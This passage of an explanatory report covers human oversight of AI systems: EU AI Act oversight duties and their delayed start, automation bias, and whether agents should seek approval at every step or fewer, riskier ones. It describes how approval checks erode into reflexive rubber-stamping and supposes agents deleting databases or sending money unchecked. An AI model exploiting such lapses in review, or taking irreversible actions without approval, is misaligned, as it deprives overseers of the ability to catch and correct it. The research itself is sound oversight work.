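The system must let its overseers understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

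None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

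Article 14 addresses attention in one respect, by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants beforehand that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, and most of the silent defects still got through.

The article sets no specific time requirements, such as a minimum for a review or an equivalent of the ten seconds in the United Nations rule for cars, and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in two seconds per decision, or that the support an organisation owes its overseers includes enough time. A single number would make little sense for systems as different as a hiring tool and a power grid controller. But without any measurements of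 recovery time, a provider would struggle to show that its overseers have enough time.

### Approval at every step, or fewer reviews?

The best argument for approving each step is that a person can refuse an action before it does any harm. A review at the end can't restore a deleted database, and by then the agent may have built an hour's work on an early mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone has to supervise a flexible agent while it runs, because people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone and testers can't anticipate everything it might do. Many organisations already let agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

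The argument against approval requests is that people stop reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approvals can erode scrutiny until people approve by reflex, and that this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this argument.

Frequent requests also waste the supervisor's attention on recovering context. Suppose a session has four instructions and the agent takes ten actions for each. If the supervisor does something else in between and needs 1.5 minutes to recover the context each time, approving all 40 actions requires an hour of recovery, before any reviewing. Reviewing once after each instruction would require six minutes of recovery and leave 54 minutes of that hour for reading and testing. Someone who watches the agent continuously avoids this delay but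 has no time for other work.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging but doesn't show that they catch more errors, since people may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which helping to plan did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately. Their own participants, who only reviewed, accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

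Choosing what to review can save as much effort as reviewing less often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work to reach 76% reliability, but only 29.6% of the other's.

Whether someone can undo an action is probably the best basis for deciding when an agent should ask first. An agent could edit files freely for later review, but stop before it sends money or deletes records. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its automatic check switched on. The engineer with three or four sessions similarly goes through items one at a time when the work affects other teams.

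Requests of this kind would be rare enough for people to read, and they should state what the agent is about to do, what it has assumed and what nobody has tested. The case for them is still mostly an inference from the failure of constant approvals. A fair experiment would give two groups equal time with the same agent. One group would approve every step while the other did a few prepared reviews, and researchers would count the harmful actions each group let through.
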